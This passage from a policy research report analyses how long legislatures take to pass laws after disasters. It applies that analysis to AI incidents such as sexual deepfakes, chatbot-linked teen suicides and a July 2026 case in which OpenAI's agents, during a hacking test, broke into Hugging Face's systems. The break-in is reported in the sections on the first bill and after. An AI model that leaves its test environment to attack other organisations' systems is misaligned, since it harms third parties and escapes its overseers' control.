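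Even the 41 cases are well-known events rather than a random sample, so failures are probably underrepresented. Other collections have the same problem. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say in *Recalibrating risk* that they mostly studied crises followed by regulatory change, because they wanted to know how regulation changes rather than whether it does. They also point out that some major rules, such as the American acid rain program of 1990, came without a crisis.

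A study that chose its events by size found a much lower rate of change. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020, using measures such as rarity, damage and the number of cantons affected. Only three led to a fundamental change in flood policy. Fundamental change is a harder test than passing any law in response, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 33 out of 41 here, but it suggests how much choosing famous cases could matter.

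### The figures by sector

The table splits the fourth sector in two because armed attacks led to laws much faster than crashes, fires and financial collapses. Lags are in months.

| Sector | Cases | Laws | Median lag of the laws | Range | Laws within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents | 11 | 8 | 16.2 | 5.4–71.5 | 1 |
| Data breaches and cyberattacks | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1.5–10.3 | 7 |
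| Pandemics and medicine disasters | 5 | 5 | 13.8 | 2.8–83 | 2 |
| Armed attacks | 8 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.3–11.5 | 7 |
| Transport, buildings and finance | 9 | 6 | 19.9 | 1.1–46.5 | 2 |

Knowing the sector would have helped a forecaster somewhat. Every law after an armed attack or a data breach came within a year, but only one of the eight laws after an industrial accident came that quickly. Four of those eight came between 13 and 17 months after the event, the closest thing to a common lag in the data. But in the same sector, the MINER Act took 5.4 months and the Seveso directive took almost six years.

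The sector figures also depend on the kind of law passed in each sector. Three of the seven laws after data breaches came from American states, and several of the federal ones were narrow. A general data security law from Congress would probably have taken much longer. The figure for medicine disasters and pandemics comes from only five cases, so one more could change it a lot.

### Does the chance of a law drop at a common point?

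If windows had a fixed length, the monthly chance of a law would fall sharply at about the same month in every case. That chance averaged 5.8 percent over the first 18 months and 3.1 percent over the next 18, but the second figure is based on only five laws.

In the earlier invented example of a fixed window, the monthly chance of a law drops to 0.5 percent after month 18. At that rate, the undecided cases would have produced about one law between months 18 and 36, but they produced five. The choice of famous cases probably inflates that number, but the inflation would have to be large for the cases to fit a common cutoff at 18 months.

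The decline also doesn't show that individual windows were closing. If every bill had its own constant chance of passing, high for easy bills and low for hard ones, the easy bills would pass first and the average chance among the remaining bills would fall. This and fading attention could produce the same decline in the pooled figures.

A single number would also have predicted individual cases poorly. Guessing the median of 8.5 months for each of the 33 laws would have been wrong by about seven months or more in 18 of them. The usual rules of thumb are no better as cutoffs, though they were never estimates of when laws pass. Only two laws passed within a month, which is how long public interest is said to last after a mass shooting. Eight took longer than the 18 months at the top of Paul Kovacs's range, and six took longer than Birkland's two years.

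### A ready bill

The clearest difference between the fast laws and the slow ones is whether a bill already existed. The table lists "none" for Three Mile Island and Bhopal because Congress had no draft of the new provisions, only a bill to which they could be added.

| Ready bill? | Cases | Led to a law | Median lag of the laws, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 7 (78%) | 3.4 |
| Partly | 15 | 12 (80%) | 5.3 |
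| None | 17 | 14 (82%) | 16.6 |

Cases with a ready bill produced laws much faster, but they were no more likely to produce one. One explanation is that a bill can be ready because legislators have argued over it for years without agreeing, and a disaster does not necessarily settle the argument. After ChoicePoint, Arkansas and Congress both had a text to work from, but only Congress had to settle the dispute over state law.

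Having a bill ready also doesn't explain why the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a law and the *Argo Merchant* spill did not. Congress had essentially the same bill each time and about 21 months to pass it. Several other things had changed by 1989, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

The classification is also open to hindsight bias. Someone who knows that a law passed quickly will look for an earlier draft and often find one, since specialists have usually proposed something. A legislature can also write some laws very quickly without an earlier draft. New South Wales had no bill ready before the Bondi Beach attack, but a limit on the number of guns a person may own is simple to draft.

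### Narrow laws and industry consent

Congress had no finished bill ready when the Sago and Upper Big Branch mines exploded. It passed a narrow law on rescue equipment after Sago, but the House defeated a broad enforcement bill after Upper Big Branch.

The mining industry accepted the narrow bill and opposed the broad one, so industry consent explains the two outcomes just as well as the scope of the bills does. We can't tell from these two cases which explanation is right. In practice they may be nearly the same, since legislators usually win an industry's consent by asking less of it. Political conditions also differed, because the narrow bill reached its final vote in the summer and the broad one after an election in which its supporters lost their majority.

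The bills that followed the Sandy Hook and Uvalde shootings are a better test of whether scope matters. Both needed 60 votes in the Senate, and only the Uvalde bill, which left out universal background checks, got them. Its narrower scope is a likely cause but not a proven one, because senators in 2022 may also have been more willing to act after another decade of shootings.

Broad laws can pass quickly too. The Patriot Act took 45 days, and the American drug law passed after thalidomide took 2.8 months, even though it went well beyond the problem thalidomide exposed. California's technology companies accepted a broad privacy act because they feared the ballot measure more. A narrow bill is therefore most useful when opponents can block a law and would be content with no law.

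### The end of a session

The US Congress passed 20 of the laws in the pool. Sixteen of them became law in the second year of a two-year term, including six in the last three months. If timing depended only on when disasters happened, we would expect the two years to be about equal. Congress probably finishes more bills of every kind late in its term, so the pattern is not specific to disasters, but it means that much of the lag between disaster and law depends on the congressional calendar.

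An approaching deadline can push a bill through or kill it. Superfund and the Upper Big Branch mine bill both came to a vote after elections in which their supporters lost a majority, and only Superfund passed. Its sponsors' late compromises might explain the difference, but they had also worked on it for more than two years, compared with eight months for the mine bill. Two cases aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

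Democrats held both chambers and the presidency throughout the Congress of 2009 and 2010, so its responses to different disasters can be compared without a change in party control. It passed laws in response to the Lehman Brothers failure and the Colgan Air crash, which happened before or just after its term began. It passed neither of the main bills that followed the Upper Big Branch and Deepwater Horizon explosions, which happened about eight months before its term ended. Congress may have run out of time on those bills. But it also passed no law in response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when it had almost 22 months left.

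The number of months left in the term might therefore be a better predictor than the number of months since the disaster, but 41 cases are too few to compare the two.

### Parliaments, presidents and majorities

The US Congress passed a law in 20 of 28 cases, with a median lag of 11.8 months. Legislatures in Britain, New Zealand, Australia and Japan passed a law in all nine of theirs, with a median lag of about four months. This seems to strongly support the idea that parliamentary governments act faster.

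Much of the apparent gap between the American and parliamentary cases probably comes from which cases become famous. An American failure gets international attention, while a disaster abroad that produced no law is less likely to be counted. The parliamentary cases also include both extremes. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons in 27 days, whereas Britain took 46.5 months to pass its first law after Grenfell and about 83 months after thalidomide. Britain's form of government can't explain its slowness after thalidomide, since the American system is supposed to be the slower one. The lack of a bill and the voluntary scheme that ministers set up instead are better explanations, although comparing the two countries doesn't show which mattered more.

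Other research also gives reason to doubt that constitutions matter so much in an emergency. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont describe a study by Shafi and Mallinson of Covid-19 policymaking in 80 countries. Shafi and Mallinson expected policy to change in more erratic bursts in federal and multi-party systems, but the pattern was similar whatever the structure, perhaps because the emergency was so urgent. Federal countries did have significantly higher death rates. The study covered emergency measures, which governments can often take without a new statute. Another study, of more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings, found that prime ministers rarely made last-minute changes to the agenda during crises, because coalition partners had already negotiated it.

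One-party control does not explain much within the United States. The bills of late 2010 failed even though one party held the presidency and both chambers. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, unanimously, and the aircraft certification law of 2020 while the two parties shared power. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a party that controls the presidency and both chambers can still need votes from its opponents. One-party control matters more in a parliament, but New Zealand's ban and the New South Wales law that followed Bondi Beach were also narrow measures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the majority from the effect of the law's narrowness.

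### When another disaster reopens the window

Four of the laws followed a second event of the same kind, and the lag is shorter if measured from that event. The *Exxon Valdez* is the most extreme case, because more spills happened during the negotiations.

| First event | Lag from the first event, in months | Later event | Lag from the later event, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* | 16.8 | *Mega Borg* fire and spill | Just over 2 |
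| Enron | 7.9 | WorldCom's admission | 1.1 |
| Bhopal | 22.4 | West Virginia chemical leak | About 14 |
| First 737 MAX crash | 26.0 | Second 737 MAX crash | 21.6 |

The shorter lags are not more accurate than the longer ones. Enron had already prompted much of the work before WorldCom's admission made it urgent, so neither date alone measures how long the response took.

The political scientist Kristin O'Donovan argues in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change* (2017) that a series of events matters more than how rare any one of them is. She studied when American states adopted policies to buy out land that often floods, using indices of the flood events in the ten years before a state changed its policy. She reasons that after one disaster people can still disagree about what the problem is and which remedy would fix it, and that repeated disasters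 make that uncertainty easier to manage.

Her results also supported the older view that a focusing event can trigger a change in policy. An exploratory part of the study suggested that the accumulation of events over the previous three years mattered as well. DeLeo and colleagues, citing her work, add that the experience of neighboring places may influence policy during fairly brief windows. Flood buyouts are a favorable case for O'Donovan's argument, because floods return to the same places and a state can see which houses flood repeatedly. Accumulation may matter less for rare events such as reactor accidents.

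Switzerland's response to flooding built up over two disasters. A flood in 1978 affected 13 cantons and caused 930 million Swiss francs in damage. It strengthened the case for keeping buildings out of risky areas, but the planning law of 1979 did not adopt the idea. After another flood in 1987, Switzerland passed a hydraulic engineering law in 1991 that put land-use planning ahead of technical measures such as river works. The lag was about four years from the 1987 flood, or about thirteen from the 1978 flood.

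Glaus and colleagues found that the three floods that changed policy were those with the highest economic damage, but the number of deaths made no clear difference. It also mattered whether a group that wanted change was already active when the flood came. Press and parliamentary attention did not seem decisive, since only one of the three floods, in 2005, received much of either. This is a problem for any theory in which a window stays open only as long as people pay attention. However, the press measure covered just four German-language newspapers, and the study classified the floods partly by whether reform followed.

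If later disasters can reopen a window, its length depends partly on how often disasters happen. In a field with frequent accidents, a bill may get several chances within a few years, so the total time to a law is a poor measure of how long any one chance lasted. A researcher who counts from the latest event will nearly always find a short lag, as the frequency of Japanese disasters in Fra.Paleo's study shows. Counting from the first event treats the years between disasters as part of one long window. A more informative record would give the date of every related event and the state of the bill at each one.

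## What have legislatures done after AI incidents?

Laws responding to sexual deepfakes and to deaths linked to chatbots took seven to sixteen months. Congress has not passed a law in response to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems. As of December 4, 4.6 months had passed since that incident, and most of the earlier disasters had not led to a law within that time either.

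### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake nude or sexual image of a real person, usually made with AI. In October 2023, students at high schools in Texas and New Jersey made deepfakes of girls in their classes. The subject became national news on January 25, 2024, when sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X and one post drew more than 45 million views.

That June, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it in December 2024 without objection. Congressional leaders added it to a year-end spending package but abandoned the package after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, and the bill died when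 the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act on January 16, 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19. That was 15.8 months after the deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread and 18.5 months after the first national news story about deepfakes at a New Jersey high school. Platforms then had a year to set up their removal systems.

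The bill was narrow, and large technology companies supported it. Civil liberties groups were the main critics, and they warned that platforms would take down lawful material to meet the 48-hour limit. Some states had acted earlier. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in 2019, and in September 2024, 7.8 months after the Swift images appeared, California made it a crime to distribute such deepfakes.

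The European Union went further and banned the tools. In the first days of January 2026, reporters found that people on X were using its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The EU was already negotiating a bill to amend the AI Act, its main AI law, chiefly to postpone rules for high-risk systems that were due to start on August 2, 2026. Lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" apps and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

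The lag was therefore at most 6.8 months, and the ban began to apply on December 2, eleven months after the Grok story. Even 6.8 months is very fast compared with the almost six years the EU took to agree on a directive after the Seveso accident. But the ban was one clause in a bill that governments badly wanted to finish by August. The pilot-safety rules after the Buffalo crash passed in a similar way, as part of a bill to extend aviation taxes.

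### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play characters. The public learned of his death on October 22, 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. A Belgian newspaper had reported a similar death in March 2023, but few Americans noticed.

Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's answers had helped him plan his death. The legislature passed Padilla's bill about two weeks later, just before its session ended, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, the last day he could. That was 11.7 months after Garcia's lawsuit and 1.6 months after the Raines'.

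The law requires companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell people they are talking to software when they might think otherwise, and to remind minors to take breaks. It also allows people who are harmed to sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show the chatbots were unlikely to encourage things such as self-harm. He argued that it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. As with gun and mine safety, the narrower of two bills on the same subject became law.

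In both cases the families' lawsuits made the deaths public. The starting date therefore depends partly on when lawyers chose to file, and the harm can stay hidden for a long time before that. California's lag would be 19.5 months if counted from Setzer's death instead of his mother's lawsuit.

Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a US Senate committee in September 2025. On October 28, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) listed protecting minors among the subjects of AI bills still pending in December 2026. By then, the federal case had been open for more than 25 months.

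### The July break-in and the first bill

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, did not yet know whose model the attacker had used. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This report counts the legislative window from July 16, although the public did not learn that an AI company was responsible until five days later.

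Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, one week after the first disclosure. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of human control. A company without a kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

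The kill-switch bill would leave CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to decide which companies, models and incidents are covered. CISA still had not finished its rule under the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks more than four and a half years later, so the bill's duties could start long after it became law.

The executive branch had already shown that it could act faster with existing powers. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

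### Three weeks in September

The next alarm came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

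These warnings only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden, and legislators and the public heard them at the same time. But they harmed nobody, and the possible harm they described was to the whole world rather than to a definable community. Still, they seem to have stirred Congress more than the break-in did, much as bird flu drew attention for the harm it might do.

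The break-in may also have made the warnings easier to believe. That same week, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack. A few days later, he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what such systems could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry had to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). An industry's main companies rarely ask for restrictions on themselves, and industry resistance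 had helped defeat several of the bills in earlier tables.

The main obstacles this time were opposition from political leaders and a lack of time. President Trump called the danger a "hoax," and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. The House had four working days left before a recess that would last until after the November elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, but he showed no sign of doing so.

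Senators had more time but had not reached an agreement. Gold and Wu (2026) reported on September 14 in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. The next day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

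*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the midterms as "essentially shut" by September 16. That window is the working days left before the election, a narrower idea than a legislative window. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate that day to pass a short kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. He thought a broader law would be impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

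*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill on September 29. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that the two parties did not yet agree on a text, so the committee could not vote on one before the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. Klobuchar, who was negotiating for the Democrats, had introduced the Take It Down Act with Cruz in 2024 and again in 2025, so poor relations between the two are an unlikely explanation for the standstill.

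### Too many bills

Legislators had several proposals, but they disagreed about what the law should do and who should enforce it. The table lists the main proposals under discussion in September.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Who would oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran | Both parties | Require a kill switch and allow the government to order a shutdown | Homeland Security |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Both parties | Test advanced models for risks such as loss of control | Energy Department |
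| FRONTIER Act, first version | Both parties | Make large developers publish safety plans, and block state laws on AI development for three years | Commerce Department |
| Kennedy | Republican | Require a shutdown mechanism that the company controls | No government control of the switch |
| Warner–Schatz | Democrats | Set enforceable standards and give officials access to models 45 days before release | A new board in the Commerce Department |

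Senator Bernie Sanders also wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. Klobuchar was negotiating a bill with Cruz and John Thune, the Republican leader. The bill was not public, but it built on one that a Senate committee had approved in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

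Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, almost ten months before the break-in. Congress therefore had at least one bill ready, but none that a majority had already accepted. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, by contrast, negotiators were arguing over a few known points in a long-debated bill.

Congress is also divided over whether a federal AI law should override state laws. Cruz wants a federal standard to replace what he calls a patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes that if the federal standard is weak. The same dispute delayed the oil spill act and has blocked a general data breach law since 2005. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which showed that senators were unwilling to override state laws without putting anything in their place.

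### A blocked bill and a voluntary accord

On September 29, Warner tried to get around the stalled talks by asking the Senate to pass by unanimous consent his bill with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given developers 30 days to report most safety or security incidents and 72 hours to report any that imminently threatened national security. Warner called it "as pared down as possible."

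Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, ignored the problem of differing state laws, and moved too hastily. He was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. His objection shows only that one senator was opposed, and the Senate has never held a vote that would show how many others were, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

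That afternoon, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It made each company responsible for developing its technology safely, listed steps to take, and left open the possibility of making them law later. Johnson praised the companies' promises of internal and external review but did not commit to legislation.

Like Britain's voluntary drug scheme after thalidomide, the accord could make a law look unnecessary, but it could also produce working rules that legislators later adopt. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to then write some of them into law.

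### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polling in which more than half of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote. The election was eight weeks after Coxon's post, whereas public interest is said to last a month after a mass shooting. But the poll question combined AI with data centers, and some of those voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills.

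Public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle to AI legislation. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported, 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI.

On November 16, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit relies on existing law, so it does not count as a law passed in response, but it could keep the incident in the news for years, and a ruling might settle liability questions that Congress has avoided.

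AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for a plan they could start on their first day, in a letter published on November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed independent testing of models, a select committee on AI, and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

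Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan to move existing bipartisan bills and create a joint committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). On December 3, Schumer announced the party's leadership team for the new Congress (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026).

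Schumer led an earlier AI effort as majority leader in 2023, when he held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg consider that a serious mistake. In 2024, a bipartisan group he had formed recommended at least $32 billion in spending on AI and its safeguards, but little came of it. Activity in Congress is therefore not a reliable sign that a law is near.

A new committee could also slow legislation down. It would need members, staff and an agreement with the existing committees about who handles which bills, and some House members objected to the idea in September for that reason. One senior Democrat supported it because the panel could learn about AI on that member's behalf.

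### Stronger bills with fewer Republicans

The bills got tougher after the election. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have dangerous models tested and blocked, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would let the regulator limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities.
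- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a license before a company releases an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set no binding federal safety standards.

These sponsors strengthened their bills. If alarm were fading and opponents were gaining ground, we would expect them to weaken the bills, as Superfund's sponsors did in late 1980. However, these sponsors were probably writing for a Congress that their party will control, so the stronger texts may reflect the election more than lasting alarm.

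The new bills have also lost some Republican support. The first FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and would have blocked state laws for three years. The revised version drops that provision, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Trump could still veto a bill that passed.

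The Trump administration has moved toward oversight without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licenses would in effect formalize what the administration already does with new models. The SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. These measures could make a law easier to pass, because companies would already be following part of it, or make it seem less urgent.

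### Has the window closed?

The window is closed if the chance of a law has fallen back to what it was before July, paused if members are still willing to act but the calendar prevents them, and open if a law could pass now. We cannot tell which is true from the time since the break-in, because about two thirds of the earlier cases still had no law after six months.

This seems to be a pause. The House left in September, when interest was near its peak, and legislators have since written more bills, not fewer. The current bills will expire 5.6 months after the break-in, when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, but sponsors can reintroduce them. The Take It Down Act expired the same way and became law four and a half months into the next Congress.

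The Take It Down Act is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Senate had already passed it once without objection and only the House still had to be persuaded. No AI safety bill had that kind of support in 2026. Cruz blamed the stalled talks on a lack of agreement, and a new Congress does not remove that problem. If the parties are as far apart in the spring as they were in September, the recess was not the reason the law failed to pass.

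Several things in the first months of 2027 would help to tell these possibilities apart:

| What happens | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Congress passes an AI safety law before January 3 | The window stayed open |
| Committees approve one of the existing bills by spring, with Republican votes and no new incident | The window had paused |
| Sponsors reintroduce the bills, but committees do not vote on them | The window had closed, or was never wide enough for these bills |
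| Committees vote only after another serious incident | The first window had closed and a second one opened |

The last two rows are the hardest to interpret because new incidents are frequent. Van Hollen's plan already cited recent cyber disruptions as well as fears about AI hacking. The election also complicates the test, because a Democratic majority would probably have made an AI law more likely even if OpenAI's agents had never left their test environment. A law in 2027 would therefore not by itself prove that the break-in opened a lasting window.

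Another sign to watch is where Congress directs its attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the technology inquiries that Democrats say they will open in January, which cover AI companies, data centers, surveillance and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the first week of December, committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China. If that scandal occupies the members and staff who would write a safety law, the window could close even while people are still talking about AI.

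### States, the EU and Congress compared

In the table, a number in brackets is the time to the last observation, as before.

| Event | Date known | Responding law or last action | Lag in months | Ready bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift deepfakes (US) | Jan. 25, 2024 | Take It Down Act, May 19, 2025 | 15.8 | Partly: a 2023 House bill |
| Setzer's death (California) | Oct. 22, 2024 | Companion-chatbot law, Oct. 13, 2025 | 11.7 | No |
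| Setzer's death (US) | Oct. 22, 2024 | No law by Dec. 4, 2026 | None (25.4) | No |
| Grok images (EU) | Jan. 2, 2026 | AI Act amendment, in force July 27, 2026 | At most 6.8 | Only the amendment that carried it |
| Hugging Face break-in (US) | July 16, 2026 | No law by Dec. 4, 2026 | None (4.6) | Partly: several competing bills |

Congress has been the slowest of the three, but five cases are too few to say by how much. The fairest comparison is the one event that both California and Congress took up. California had a law within a year, while Congress still has none after two years. The pattern was the same with data breaches.

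When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California and the EU already had rules for the most advanced models, while Congress was still deciding whether the country should have any. California and the EU had both acted without a disaster first. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, a year after Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill. The EU's AI Act put duties on companies that make general-purpose models.

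## How well does the record support forecasts of AI regulation?

The past cases support only a rough forecast. Together, they suggest about a 38 percent chance that Congress will pass a law by early December 2027 in response to the July 2026 break-in. The cyber cases alone suggest 75 percent, but there are very few of them.

### From the survival curve to a forecast

A forecaster takes a starting probability from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and updates it as months pass without a law. If S(m) is the share of events that still have no law after m months, the chance of a law in the next 12 months, given none by month m, is 1 − S(m+12)/S(m).

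On December 4, 2026, 4.6 months had passed since the break-in. Of the 41 pooled cases, 29 had no law after 4.6 months, and 11 of those 29 got one in the following year. On this record, the chance of a law in the year after December 4 is 38 percent.

Four of the eight cyber cases had no law after 4.6 months, and three of those four (75 percent) had one a year later. The table shows how both forecasts change if Congress still has not acted.

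| Months without a law | Chance in the next 12 months, all cases | Chance in the next 12 months, cyber cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 88% |
| 4.6 (December 4, 2026) | 38% | 75% |
| 12 (July 2027) | 37% | 0% |
| 24 (July 2028) | 24% | 0% |

The cyber forecast falls to zero because the only case left after the first year is the federal response to ChoicePoint, which has gone more than 21 years without a general law. That does not mean an AI law would be impossible after July 2027. Even the current forecasts are imprecise. Standard 95 percent intervals run from 23 to 56 percent for the pooled cases and from 30 to 95 percent for the cyber cases, and the calculation treats the cases as a random sample, which they are not.

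The formula also counts abandoned bills as cases that might still produce a law. Sponsors are still working on the AI bills, so a forecaster could drop the cases that had already failed. Dropping them raises the pooled forecast from 38 to 39 percent now and from 37 to 43 percent in July 2027.

### Choosing the reference class

The break-in was a cyberattack, but most laws passed after data breaches dealt with notifying people, sharing information or punishing companies that lost data. A law on advanced AI would regulate the company that builds the hazard, as laws on oil tankers and coal mines do. The next table applies the same calculation to several reference classes.

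| Reference class | Cases with no law after 4.6 months | Law within the next 12 months | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 29 | 11 | 38% |
| US Congress only | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| Industrial accidents | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Cyber cases | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Cyber cases plus three more large breaches | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The last row adds the breaches at Adobe, Adult Friend Finder and Facebook, which were very large but led to no federal law. This cuts the cyber forecast from 75 to 43 percent, so much of the gap between it and the other forecasts seems to come from which breaches the sample includes.

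The agreement among the other rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because the groups overlap and consist mostly of famous events. A forecaster could also pick cases in which Congress was divided over replacing state laws, as it is on AI, such as the *Argo Merchant*, *Exxon Valdez* and ChoicePoint. None of these had led to a law after 16.6 months, although the Oil Pollution Act came days after that point in the *Exxon Valdez* case. These cases give a forecast of zero, but they are easy to choose once we know how they ended.

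The starting date matters less. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes the Senate's bipartisan talks in September mainly to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Counting from Coxon's post on September 8 instead of the July break-in leaves the pooled forecast at 38 percent and raises the cyber forecast to 83 percent.

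The 38 percent estimate should be lower for two reasons. First, the pooled cases include any statute that changed the duties of those who create or oversee a hazard, such as the one that required free credit freezes after the Equifax breach. A law that makes AI developers test their models is harder to pass than just any law about AI. Second, almost all of the next 12 months fall in the first year of a new Congress, and only four of the 20 federal laws in the pool passed in a first year. The pooled curve gives a 60 percent chance of a law by the end of that Congress in January 2029.

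Other facts raise the probability of a law by December 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, and further incidents are likely. The record can't show how much weight to give each fact, so an estimate more precise than "between a quarter and a half" would be hard to defend.

### The argument over warning shots

In AI debates, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger clear. Many people who work on AI governance expect one to bring regulation. Legislators are reluctant to restrict an industry because of a harm that has never happened, and an incident lets them respond to a demonstrated failure. On this view, advocates should draft bills now so that they are ready when an incident occurs.

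The record partly supports preparing bills in advance. Where a bill was ready, laws passed much faster, but they were no more likely to pass. Congress already had AI bills when the break-in happened, and drafting more would not settle whether federal law should replace state law. Preparation would probably help more if it included negotiating that dispute before the next incident.

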